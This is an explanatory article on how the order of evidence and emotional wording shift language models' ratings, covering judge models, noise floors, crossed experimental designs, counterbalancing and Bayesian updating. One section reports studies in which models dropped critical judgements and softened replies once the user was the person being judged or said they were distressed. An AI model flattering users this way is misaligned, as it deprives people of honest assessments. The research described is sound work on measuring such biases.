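# Order effects and emotional anchoring in language models' judgements

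## What are order effects and emotional anchoring in a language model's judgements?

An order effect occurs when presenting the same material in a different order changes a judgement. Emotional anchoring occurs when emotional material shifts a judgement of facts without changing those facts. Psychologists documented order effects in jurors, physicians and survey respondents long before anyone looked for them in language models. The question is now practical because developers use these models to grade answers, review code and moderate comments, and researchers are testing them on criminal cases and moral disputes.

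In an invented case, a shop owner accuses a cashier of taking £200 from the till. A camera shows the cashier alone at the till an hour before the owner found the money missing. A colleague also had a key that day and has since paid off a debt of about £200. A user asks a language model how likely it is that the cashier took the money, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). If the user retells the case with the colleague's key and debt before the camera evidence, the facts are the same, so on the face of it the rating should be the same too. The rating also has no obvious reason to change if the user keeps the original order but adds that the owner wept when he opened the till. His tears may bear on how much harm the theft did, but they are not evidence about who did it.

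### How a model produces a judgement

A language model is a program, usually a neural network, trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The text given to the model is the prompt. In the cashier example, the prompt would contain an instruction, the facts and the rating question.

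Because a language model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can yield a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how widely the answers vary. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, which compares two OpenAI models with human participants, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) used the default temperature of 1 and then checked the results at 0.2, where answers vary less. Researchers deal with the remaining variation by repeated sampling, which means running the identical prompt many times and recording the average rating or the share of each answer. An effect of order or tone has to exceed the noise floor, which is the variation between identical runs.

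A model's answers can vary little between runs. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines how readily models agree with users, 82.7% of model-item pairs produced the same answer in all 33 runs, even though 12 of those runs listed the options in the opposite order. GPT-5-mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23.3 percentage points on yes/no questions. Consistency across identical runs is a separate property from consistency across presentations, as *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) points out, and agreement with human raters is a third. A model that always returned 7 for one version of the cashier's case and 5 for the other would be perfectly repeatable but still sensitive to order.

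A judge model is a language model that people use to score or compare texts, often texts by other models. In the simplest format, it gives one text a single rating. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge analyses a text step by step, then gives it a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In another, the judge sees two responses, A and B, side by side and says which is better. A rubric, or written scoring guide, may describe what each score level means, so that the judge picks the description that fits best, or it may list several criteria for the judge to score together.

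Scores on separate criteria then have to become one number. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) does this with a weighted sum:

V(X) = Σ wⱼ · y(X, cⱼ)

Here y is 1 if response X meets criterion cⱼ and 0 if it does not. Each weight wⱼ is a whole number between −10 and 10 that reflects clinical severity. For example, a response that meets two desirable criteria weighted 8 and 5 and one harmful criterion weighted −6 scores 7.

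### The invariance requirement

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, put the requirement under test in one line. Let x be the judge's input, s(x) its score, and T a transformation that leaves the factual content and logical structure alone. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E is the expected value, in practice the average over repeated runs. They wrote the equation for changes of surface such as tone or stated authorship, and it serves equally well when T only rearranges the material. A single 5 followed by a single 6 is no violation. Averages of 5.1 and 6.3 over several hundred runs of each version would be.

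Bessis and colleagues also use probability theory to argue that the order of evidence should not affect a judgement. The probability that two pieces of evidence A and B both hold is P(A)P(B|A), the chance of A times the chance of B given A. It also equals P(B)P(A|B), whatever A and B are. Someone who updates a belief in the cashier's guilt by the rules of probability therefore reaches the same figure whether the camera or the key comes first. If the final rating changes with the order, some of the weight of the evidence has come from its position in the sequence.

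Reordering can change many individual verdicts without changing the average score, if it raises the score in half of the cases and lowers it in the other half. Researchers therefore also report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the new presentation reverses the decision. Order may also have an effect without changing the decision. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a research proposal and a version of it with a planted flaw. Even when a model picked the sound proposal in both orders, the order often changed its reported confidence and the length of its written reasoning.

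### What "order" can mean

The cashier's case concerns the order of evidence, the sequence of facts within one case. Bessis and colleagues reversed the incriminating and exonerating parts of real criminal cases and found higher guilt ratings when the incriminating part came last. Human experts can show order effects too. Bessis and colleagues cite an experiment by Bergus and colleagues (1998) in which physicians' diagnoses differed depending on whether laboratory results or examination findings came first.

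The order of answer options can affect which one a model picks, separately from how the model combines evidence. Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list, regardless of its content. Its direction varies between models and tasks. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, the model Jev favoured the second position in all three choice tasks, Clef stayed close to neutral, and Perplexity's preference changed direction with the task. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) also treats a rubric's list of described score levels as an implicit multiple-choice question, in which a judge may favour whichever level the prompt lists first or last.

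They also varied the order of the scoring criteria, for example by placing coherence before or after relevance when the judge scored both. The scores still shifted, even though the judge was choosing a number from a range for each criterion rather than picking from a list of options.

Finally, the order of cases can affect a model's judgements when it assesses many items in one conversation. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asks whether a code reviewer that has just rejected ten submissions judges the eleventh fairly. Temkit gave 11 models the same test items, sometimes alone and sometimes after a series of earlier questions and answers in which 90% of the verdicts were "yes" or 90% were "no". Later verdicts shifted towards the earlier ones. The average shift was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and one small model shifted the other way, but mostly negative histories had 1.62 times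 as much effect as mostly positive ones. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The position of the one-sided stretch within a fifty-verdict history made no difference either, so this effect seems to depend on which cases came before and hardly at all on how recent they were. Temkit distinguishes it from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, because no user in the experiment expressed an opinion.

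### Where emotion can enter

Affective tone is the emotional colouring of a text, as distinct from the facts it reports, and valence is whether an emotion is positive or negative. A narrator can add emotion by naming a feeling while describing an action. Saim and Jiang (2026) added such feelings to posts in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* For example, they made two versions of a post about buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, one beginning "Feeling joy" and the other "Feeling remorse". The purchase was the same in both, but additions like these changed the models' ratings of moral acceptability.

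Emotion can also come from the wording of the description. "The till was £200 short" and "the till was a heartbreaking £200 short" describe the same loss. The second is a content-preserving rewrite of the first, because it changes the tone but keeps every relevant fact. The owner's tears in the opening case are similar, but they add an irrelevant fact. Xu, Li and colleagues list emotional tone, length and stated authorship among the surface cues that judge models respond to.

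The user's mood can also affect the judgements a model expresses. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models posts in which people described their own conduct. In one, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. Each model first evaluated the post as the account of an unnamed narrator, then replied to the same text as if the user had written it. Depending on the model, between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical judgements from the first stage disappeared in the second. A note that the user had lately been sad, lonely or distressed softened most models' replies further. Comparing these outputs doesn't show whether the mood changed the model's assessment of the juror or only what it wrote when addressing the juror directly. The user's tone seems to matter less on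 questions with right answers. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that emotional opening phrases mostly produced small changes in accuracy, with the clearest changes in social tasks.

Anchoring is the pull of an early value or impression on later judgements, as when the asking price of a house draws a buyer's own estimate towards it. Primacy is the extra influence of what comes first, and recency is the extra influence of what comes last. In the strict sense, emotional anchoring means that emotional material comes early and pulls on what the model judges afterwards. In the looser sense, the material can appear anywhere. Adding a sad sentence in one fixed place can therefore show only the looser effect. To show the strict effect, an experimenter has to test the same sentence both early and late, and find a larger shift when it is early. A larger shift when it is late would be recency,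 the opposite of the pattern expected from anchoring.

### When sensitivity is not an error

Some rearrangements change the facts a text describes. Readers take the order of telling as the order of events, so "he drank and drove home" means something different from "he drove home and drank", and a model that rated the two alike would be making a mistake. Order can also convey emphasis. Bessis and colleagues note that later statements in ordinary language often work as updates or conclusions, and that speakers may save their best argument for the end. A model trained on human writing could learn these patterns and apply them to a case file whose order has no meaning.

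The general form of this defence comes from research on framing, which studies how equivalent descriptions affect people's choices. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue that the rule against such effects rests on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that a description carries no information beyond its literal content. Speakers more often call a half-full glass "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener who hears those words can infer that it probably was. Similarly, a doctor who cites 85% survival rather than 15% mortality may be signalling that the treatment compares well with others. The second assumption is that a rational person always has a complete ranking of the options. Someone who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 has no exact price at which their decision must change, so if the framing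 determines their decision within that range, neither choice is wrong. Sarah Fisher, of University College London, adds that people with imperfect knowledge may not recognise that two descriptions are equivalent, so treating them differently need not be irrational.

This only partly excuses a judge model. When a program shuffles two answers at random, their positions carry no information, so a habit that is useful in conversation produces unfair scores. The point about incomplete rankings is stronger, and Temkit's results partly fit it, because the effect of earlier verdicts was about twice as large on items where the model's own answer already varied from run to run. But that point can justify only a single choice. If two essays are too close to call, the model may reasonably pick either, but if it picks the one shown first nearly every time, the author whose essay comes second has a legitimate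 complaint.

Whether emotion should affect a model's judgement depends largely on what the model has to judge. The Sentencing Council (2019), which issues guidelines to the criminal courts of England and Wales, lets a court reduce a sentence for remorse if it is satisfied that the remorse is genuine. It warns that a simple assertion may not be enough, and that a lack of remorse must never count as an aggravating factor. By that standard, a model may consider remorse when judging how severely to punish, although two words at the head of a sentence are weak evidence of it. Likewise, the owner's tears could inform a judgement of harm, but not a judgement of who took the money. Sensitivity to a change is therefore legitimate when the change supplies something that a careful assessor would use to answer the question. By the same test, a model can be wrong to ignore an emotional cue, and Saim and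 Jiang leave open whether the steadiest model in their experiment was robust or insensitive to cues that matter.

### Scoring, screening and advice

Developers use judge models' scores as the reward signal when they train other models, so a bias in the judge can pass unnoticed into those models, as Xu, Li and colleagues warn. Even a small average shift in scores can have a large effect. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that changing only the order of the rubric changed which candidate response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts, which would change the output of a system that keeps only the top-ranked response.

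The same difficulty arises when models screen people's work. The models in *Tampered ML* often picked the sound research proposal in one order and the flawed one in the other. In these cases, the model's explanation for its correct choice usually identified the planted flaw (92% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6), so the correct choices were not mostly lucky guesses. The models could find the flaw, but the order of presentation still determined whether they acted on it.

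A user asking for advice normally sees one answer to one version of the story and has nothing to compare it with. Li and colleagues accept that a user's distress may warrant empathy, but the users who get the gentlest replies because of their emotional state may be those who most need to hear that they are in the wrong. In law, Bessis and colleagues worry less that a model will replace the judge than that people will treat its output as an especially objective opinion. Human judges also show order effects, but a single model consulted across many courts would repeat the same one in every case.

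## How can the effect of order or tone be separated from content and chance?

If a model rates the cashier's guilt at 5 in one telling and 7 in another, the difference may come from the change in order or tone, from a fact accidentally added with the new wording, or from chance. Chance is the easiest of these to measure.

### The noise floor

Suppose the question is simply whether the cashier took the money, and the model answers yes with probability p on every run. Two runs of the same prompt disagree if the first gives yes and the second no, which has probability p(1 − p), or if the reverse happens, which is equally likely. So

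noise floor = 2p(1 − p)

If a model gives one of two verdicts with probability p, two independent runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 42% at p = 0.7, peaks at 50% when the model is evenly split, and falls to 9.5% at p = 0.95. If an experimenter reverses the evidence in many cases where p = 0.7, runs each version once and finds that 42% of the verdicts flipped, the reversal may have had no effect.

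The remedy is to rerun each version and compare. Let p be the probability of yes in one order and q the probability in the other. Runs from different orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two noise floors leaves

excess flips = (p − q)²

If reversing the evidence lowers the probability that a model answers yes from 0.7 to 0.5, two runs with opposite orders will disagree 50% of the time. But two runs with the same order would disagree 46% of the time on average, by chance alone. The 20-point shift raises the flip rate by only 4 points, so comparing the share of yes answers over many runs is a much more sensitive test than counting flips.

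Some noise remains even at temperature zero, where the software takes the most probable token every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero through Google's cloud platform and measured the share of pairs of runs that disagreed. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so if the verdicts on a comparison split 8 to 2, 16 pairs disagree, or 36%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, the average disagreement was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same company.

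Repeated runs disagree mostly on close comparisons. In a pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40 of 50 comparisons produced the same verdict in all ten runs, while in the other 10, about a third of the pairs of runs disagreed. A noise floor averaged over all comparisons therefore understates chance variation in the close ones, where order is most likely to change the verdict.

Ayyagari also swapped the order of the two answers in a pilot. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate between identical runs was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same model won overall in both. The similar rates show that the noise doesn't depend on the order, but they are weak evidence that order has no effect on verdicts. Neither rate measures how often a verdict changed when the answers were swapped, and the answers came from models of clearly different strength.

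Changing how a prompt is presented can reverse a model's verdicts far more often than rerunning the same prompt does. Using *MAWILE*, a tool for auditing judge models, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, when comparing answers to search questions, reversed 0.3% to 0.4% of its verdicts on a rerun and 13.8% to 16.0% after changes that preserved the meaning. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found that, in a tool-use test, rewording the prompt made one small Llama model's scores vary about 58 times as much as rerunning the same prompt did.

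For numerical ratings, chance variation can be measured as the standard deviation of repeated ratings of the same item. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten research papers ten times each on a 10-point scale. Ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so a one-point gap between two reviews of the same paper is ordinary for Gemini and not very unusual for GPT-5.5.

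### Crossing order with tone

Researchers who know the noise floor can start to vary order and tone. If they vary them one at a time, they miss any effect of the combination, and if they change both in a single new version, they can't tell which one mattered. A crossed design includes every combination and treats each rating as a sum:

score = item + order + tone + order×tone + error

The item term stands for the case, which is the same in every version, so it cancels when comparing versions of one case. The order and tone terms are the average shifts from changing each one. The order×tone term, or interaction, is whatever the combination adds beyond those two shifts, and the error term is run-to-run noise.

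In an invented experiment, a model rates the cashier's guilt 200 times for each of four versions of the story. The camera evidence comes before or after the mention of the colleague's key, and the story opens with either "The owner opened the till" or "The owner wept as he opened the till".

| Average rating | Camera first | Camera last | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
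| Emotional opening | 5.4 | 6.8 | +1.4 |
| **Tone effect** | +0.4 | +1.2 | |

The main effect of order is the average of 0.6 and 1.4, which is 1.0 point. The main effect of tone is the average of 0.4 and 1.2, which is 0.8 points. The interaction is the difference between the two order effects, 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 points, with order mattering more than twice as much in the emotional version. Someone who compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells would see a rise of 1.8 points and might attribute all of it to tone.

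Both emotional versions put the tears at the start, so this interaction does not yet show emotional anchoring in the strict sense. Testing for that requires comparing the emotional sentence at the start and at the end, with a neutral sentence tested in both places too, because any new opening pushes the evidence further down. If the emotional sentence raises the rating by 0.6 more than the neutral one at the start of the story and by 0.2 more at the end, the early position adds 0.4 to the effect of emotion.

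Real experiments use the same layout for other factors. Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote 126 papers in all four combinations of native-like or non-native-like English and confident or hesitant phrasing, to see whether the effect of one factor held at both levels of the other. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) crosses up to three factors, because in an ordinary yes/no question the verdict, the word "yes" and the printed position all change together.

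### Counterbalancing the order

Counterbalancing two options means showing the model X before Y in half of the runs and Y before X in the other half. If the model picks X 80% of the time when X comes first and 50% when X comes second, its preference for X averaged over both positions is 65%, and moving X from second to first makes the model 30 percentage points more likely to pick it.

With more options there are soon too many orders to try them all. A cheaper method uses rotations. Start with any order, move the first option to the end, and repeat until every option has been first. Then reverse the starting order and rotate that in the same way. For three options, this gives six orders:

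| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | A | B | C |
| | B | C | A |
| | C | A | B |
| Reverse | C | B | A |
| | B | A | C |
| | A | C | B |

Each letter appears twice in every column, so a constant preference for any position helps all three options equally. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues applied the method to rubrics with five score levels, which takes ten orders instead of the full 120. Unlike the orders for three options, these ten place two levels side by side only if they are adjacent in the original list or at its two ends, so level 1 never appears beside level 3. If a judge assesses a level by contrast with its neighbour, rotation won't cancel that effect, although random orders will on average.

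Averaging ten readings reduces chance variation even if the order never changes, so Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues compared the ten rotated lists with a single list that the judge read ten times. They also fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the text, the score level and the position. A judge that keeps choosing level 4 at the bottom of the list may be lenient or may favour that position. The statistical model can separate these explanations only because every level appears in every position.

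Some comparisons remain valid when the order is fixed. In Ayyagari's main experiment, the reference answer always came first and the candidate model's answer second. Any position bias then affects all the candidates in much the same way and leaves most of their ranking intact, but it raises or lowers each candidate's win rate against the reference by an unknown amount.

Reordering the evidence within a case can also change the apparent timeline. In the cashier's case, the experimenter can prevent this by dating each piece of evidence in the text and moving each piece as a block.

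### Changing the tone without changing the facts

Researchers usually change the tone by inserting a fixed phrase, rewriting the whole text or appending a note, but any of these can change more than the tone.

Adding a fixed emotional phrase can change the tone of a text while leaving the rest unchanged. Saim and Jiang used four templates: "Feeling [emotion]", "Out of [emotion]", "In my [emotion]" and an adverb such as "angrily". "Feeling anger" reports a mood, whereas "out of anger" gives a motive, and motives matter to moral judgement. The emotion word may also add information about the situation. Remorse implies that the narrator thinks the act was wrong, and relief implies that something unpleasant has ended. Some of the original posts were fragments, such as "buying a purebred puppy", while the emotional versions were complete first-person sentences. Comparing the positive and negative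 versions with each other avoids this difference in form.

A full rewrite sounds more natural but gives the writer, usually another language model, more chances to alter something. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) trained a model to rewrite maths problems in six emotions at adjustable intensity. At the low settings they chose for their main experiment, at least 98% of the rewrites kept the mathematical content. At the highest setting, an automatic check found all the original quantities in only 0.2% of the rewrites, but human annotators judged 38% of a small sample to be equivalent to the originals. Stronger emotion seems to make the content harder to preserve, and readers don't catch every loss.

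For maths problems, an experimenter can check that two versions have the same content by matching their numbers. For a case file, someone who doesn't know which version is the original can list every factual claim in each version and how certain it is, and the experimenter can then compare the lists.

Certainty needs to be checked separately because an overall similarity score can miss it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers in more confident and more hesitant language. Both versions scored at least 0.998 out of 1 on a measure of similarity in meaning. On AlignScore, which measures factual consistency, the confident version scored 0.965 and the hesitant one 0.895, which rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed words like "may" and "clearly". "The method may improve accuracy" does claim less than "the method improves accuracy", so a reviewer who gives it a lower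 score is not obviously making a mistake. The hesitant version also raised the number of hedging expressions from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words, while the confident version lowered it only to 0.8, so a gap between a reviewer's scores for the two versions may be due more to added hesitation than to added confidence.

Attributing a fact to a speaker can also reduce its effect on a model's judgement. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the same sentence either as something they had "learned" or as something "someone said". The second wording changed their probability estimates less in 13 of 15 set-ups. Rewriting "the key was missing" as "he sobbed that the key was missing" therefore adds attribution as well as emotion.

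Adding a note leaves the case itself unchanged, but a single note can introduce several changes at once. The note about a sad or lonely user in the experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, also adds length and a fact about the user. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether seeing an earlier score moves a judge's new score towards it. Their note gave both the earlier score and an attempt number, while in the comparison note they told the judge only that the text was a revision. They therefore attribute the difference to the whole note, not to the earlier score alone.

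Inserting neutral text of equal length in the same place controls for length and position. A judge may have good reason to respond to length. In one MAWILE audit, the planning model did not count a change in length as neutral, because the rubric rewarded depth. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) uses matched sentences in a task where models choose which of two groups to save. In one version, the user would be "really happy" if the model favoured a group, and in the other, if that group preferred the colour purple. For most models, the request to favour a group had more than twice the effect of the sentence about purple. For Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, the sentence about purple still had about two-fifths of the effect of the request. This control removes the request but keeps the happiness, so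 a test of tone also needs a sentence that keeps the request and removes the happiness.

Blandfort and colleagues also ran every cue in both directions, once in favour of each group. Testing both directions can also separate the effect of valence from that of emotion in general. Suppose a model rates the cashier's guilt at 5.0 with a neutral sentence, 5.2 with a joyful one and 5.8 with a sad one. The two emotional versions average 5.5, so emotion of either kind adds 0.5, and valence then raises the rating by 0.3 for sadness or lowers it by 0.3 for joy. An experimenter who had tested only the sad sentence would have attributed the full 0.8 increase to sadness.

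Human raters can catch what automatic checks miss, provided they don't know which version is which. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), one annotator saw pairs of texts labelled only A and B, with the answer key kept in a separate file. The annotator identified the tone of each text, then recorded whether it preserved the event and the sentiment. Separate questions are useful because a rewrite can have the intended tone but lose the event. However, a single annotator's ratings cannot show how far people agree. Dokme and colleagues used three annotators for each item.

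The neutral version also needs checking. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models add emotional wording when they revise essays, whereas human editors typically change it by less than 5%. If a model writes the emotional version, the fairest comparison is therefore a neutral version by the same model, not the human original. Dokme and colleagues included non-emotional paraphrases for this comparison, and they also had the emotional problems rewritten into neutral language. Most of the lost accuracy returned after this second rewrite, whereas it should have stayed low if the first rewrite had damaged the problems.

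### Why cases, not runs, are the unit

An experiment with 20 cases and 100 runs of each version has 2,000 ratings per version but still only 20 cases. More runs show more precisely how order affects those 20, and they reveal nothing about whether a twenty-first would behave in the same way. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the order effect from case to case, and σ_r the run-to-run standard deviation of the difference between one rating in each order. With N cases and R runs per version, the standard error of the average effect is

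√(σ_c²/N + σ_r²/(N·R))

Extra runs per case shrink only the second term. With σ_c = 0.6 and σ_r = 1.0, 20 cases with 100 runs each give a standard error of 0.14, and 1,000 runs per case would lower it only to 0.13. Spreading the original 2,000 runs over 200 cases lowers it to 0.05. Treating all 2,000 differences from the 20 cases as independent would give an incorrect standard error of 0.03 and make many chance results appear significant.

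Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid ratings of 20 texts and treated the texts as the units of analysis. They estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws 20 texts from the 20 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the average effect. Each draw keeps all versions and runs of a text together. The middle 95% of the results from 10,000 draws form the interval. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the interval for the effect of the note was still wide, from −1.14 to −0.25 points on a scale of 0 to 5, even though the researchers had requested 8,000 ratings in each condition.

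Nearly identical cases should also stay together as one unit. For example, some of Saim and Jiang's scenarios come in groups of four that differ by a few words.

A mixed model is the main alternative to the bootstrap. It estimates the average effects of order and tone while letting each case have its own baseline rating (a random intercept) and its own sensitivity to a change in order or tone (a random slope). Without the random slope, the model assumes that the change affects every case equally, which makes the estimates look too precise, as they do when each run is counted as an independent observation.

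Neither method corrects for selectively missing answers. In one condition of the experiment by Blandfort and colleagues, an emotional appeal to save men, combined with a larger group of men, led Llama 3.3 70B to give invalid answers, mostly refusals, 51% of the time. If an analysis drops such answers, a change in willingness to answer can look like a change in judgement, so researchers need to report refusals for each version separately.

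### Ceilings and opposing shifts

Order and tone can't raise a rating that is already at the top of the scale. Ayyagari's principal judge gave answers on one benchmark an average of 9.58 out of 10, which leaves little room for an upward effect. Jhang points out that a model whose probability estimate starts at 100% likewise can't move up when it reads supporting evidence. Jhang's design pairs a strengthening sentence with a weakening one and takes half the difference between the two resulting estimates. The starting estimate cancels out, but if it is 100%, only the weakening sentence can have an effect.

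Huang describes this saturation with a formula for yes/no answers:

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the model's leaning on a dilemma, from −1 to 1, m is the push from the wording or position, and s is how gradually the answers turn from no to yes. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. If m and s are both 0.2, the push moves the probability between 27% and 73% on an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0), but only between 95% and 99% on one where the model leans strongly one way (θ = 0.8). A test made up of easy cases can therefore make a susceptible model look robust. Huang found that GPT-5.4-mini's near-zero score, with no reasoning effort requested, was accurate, because 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. Gemini 3 Flash had only three close calls, and its average was flat because a pull towards the word "no" offset a pull towards the first option.

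A null result is more convincing if the same test can detect a known bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found little preference for native-like English, so they told three of the reviewers to put substantial weight on style and ran the test again. All three then clearly favoured the native-like versions. Hassell and colleagues similarly check that a judge lowers its score when they damage an answer. Gemma 3 4B had the steadiest scores of their three judges on one benchmark but also missed the most damage, so some of its steadiness came from insensitivity to answer quality.

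The excess flip rate detects opposing shifts that cancel in the average. If a new order raises the probability of yes by 0.3 in half of the cases and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, the excess is 0.3², or 9 percentage points, because squaring removes the sign. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) instead counts flips by direction to test whether reversals one way outnumber reversals the other way. Chance alone produces equal numbers of each, so an imbalance points to a systematic shift, but equal numbers could mean either pure noise or real effects that cancel.

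Gemini 3.5 Flash's paper reviews show how hard it can be to separate the effect of writing style from chance. The model accepted 11.1% of the papers only when they were in native-like English and 10.9% only in non-native-like English, with the same average rating for both. More than a fifth of the decisions therefore changed with the style of English, but ratings also varied by 1.24 points between identical runs, so chance alone could account for many of these changes. To find out how many, the researchers would need to have the model review the same version of each paper twice and count the decisions that change.

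## Does the order of evidence change a verdict?

People and language models judging criminal cases tend to give higher guilt ratings if the incriminating evidence comes last. In a test with scientific evidence, several models instead gave slightly more weight to a finding that came first. Both patterns conflict with the rules of probability, under which the same evidence leads to the same conclusion in any order.

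### Why the order should drop out

Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of guilt are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how probable that evidence would be if the person were guilty, divided by how probable it would be if the person were innocent. The rule multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn, or equivalently adds the logarithms:

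log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂)

Suppose the camera evidence is four times as probable if the cashier is guilty as if the cashier is innocent, and the evidence about the colleague's key and debt is half as probable. For someone who starts at even odds, the odds of guilt go from 1 to 4 to 2 if the camera evidence comes first, and from 1 to ½ to 2 if it comes second. Either order gives a 67% probability of guilt. In decibans, a unit equal to ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio, the camera evidence adds 6 and the key and debt subtract 3, for a total of 3 in either order.

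The same evidence can correctly change a probability by different amounts depending on when it arrives. The camera evidence adds 30 percentage points if it comes first and 33 if it comes second. In an example from *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, a likelihood ratio of 2 adds 17 points to a probability that starts at even odds, but only 4 points if the odds are already 10 to 1. An order effect is therefore a difference between the final judgements, and a larger change late in the sequence doesn't prove one.

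Multiplying the separate ratios works only if neither piece of evidence changes the other's ratio. Suppose two witnesses, A and B, have discussed what they saw. If A's statement comes first, it has a ratio of 3, and B's then multiplies that by only 1.2. If B's comes first, it has a ratio of 2, and A's multiplies that by 1.8. The product is 3.6 both times. An assessor who overlooks the witnesses' discussion gets 3 × 2 = 6 in either order, which is a mistake but not an order effect. Researchers can detect an order effect without knowing whether the defendant was guilty, since at least one of two different answers to the same evidence must be wrong.

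### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known account of how people depart from this rule is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in full in 1992. It treats the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the strength of belief after item k, from 0 to 1, and s(xₖ) is the person's evaluation of that item. When people judge whether an item counts for or against a claim, the reference point R is 0 and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to +1. The weight wₖ is αSₖ₋₁ for unfavourable evidence and β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for favourable evidence, where α and β measure the person's sensitivity to each kind. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same disconfirming item has more impact when the anchor, Sₖ₋₁, is larger.

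This rule produces recency. Set α and β to 1, start with a belief in guilt of 0.5, and take an incriminating item worth +0.4 and an exonerating item worth −0.4:

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating, then exonerating | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Exonerating, then incriminating | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

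The first item pushes the belief away from where the second item pushes it, so the second has more room to move it. With these settings, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by the product of the two strengths, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, wherever the belief starts. If both items are incriminating, the order makes no difference. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the same predictions of strong recency for conflicting information and no order effect for consistent information.

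Experiments support the first prediction and suggest that the effect is hard to remove. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when evidence conflicts. The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, and it persisted after training. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned from repeated trials how a plane's route and identification related to whether it was hostile or commercial, but their later judgements still generally fitted the model.

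### Jurors, judges and the last word

Legal experiments give less uniform results. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) briefly reviews studies of evidence order and finds that most report recency, but some report primacy or both. Theory also allows for either effect. Engel, Glöckner and Timme point out in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* that people who try to make conflicting evidence cohere may interpret later evidence to fit an early impression, or may let the final item decide. The effects can also be small. In a 2002 experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, the mean probability of guilt was 0.72 when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution and 0.75 in the reverse order.

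Medical findings are also mixed. In an earlier task, physicians' diagnoses had depended on the order of information. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) re-examined that task with a different presentation format and found no order effect. One possible reason is that the original experimenters asked for an initial judgement, which may have served as an anchor.

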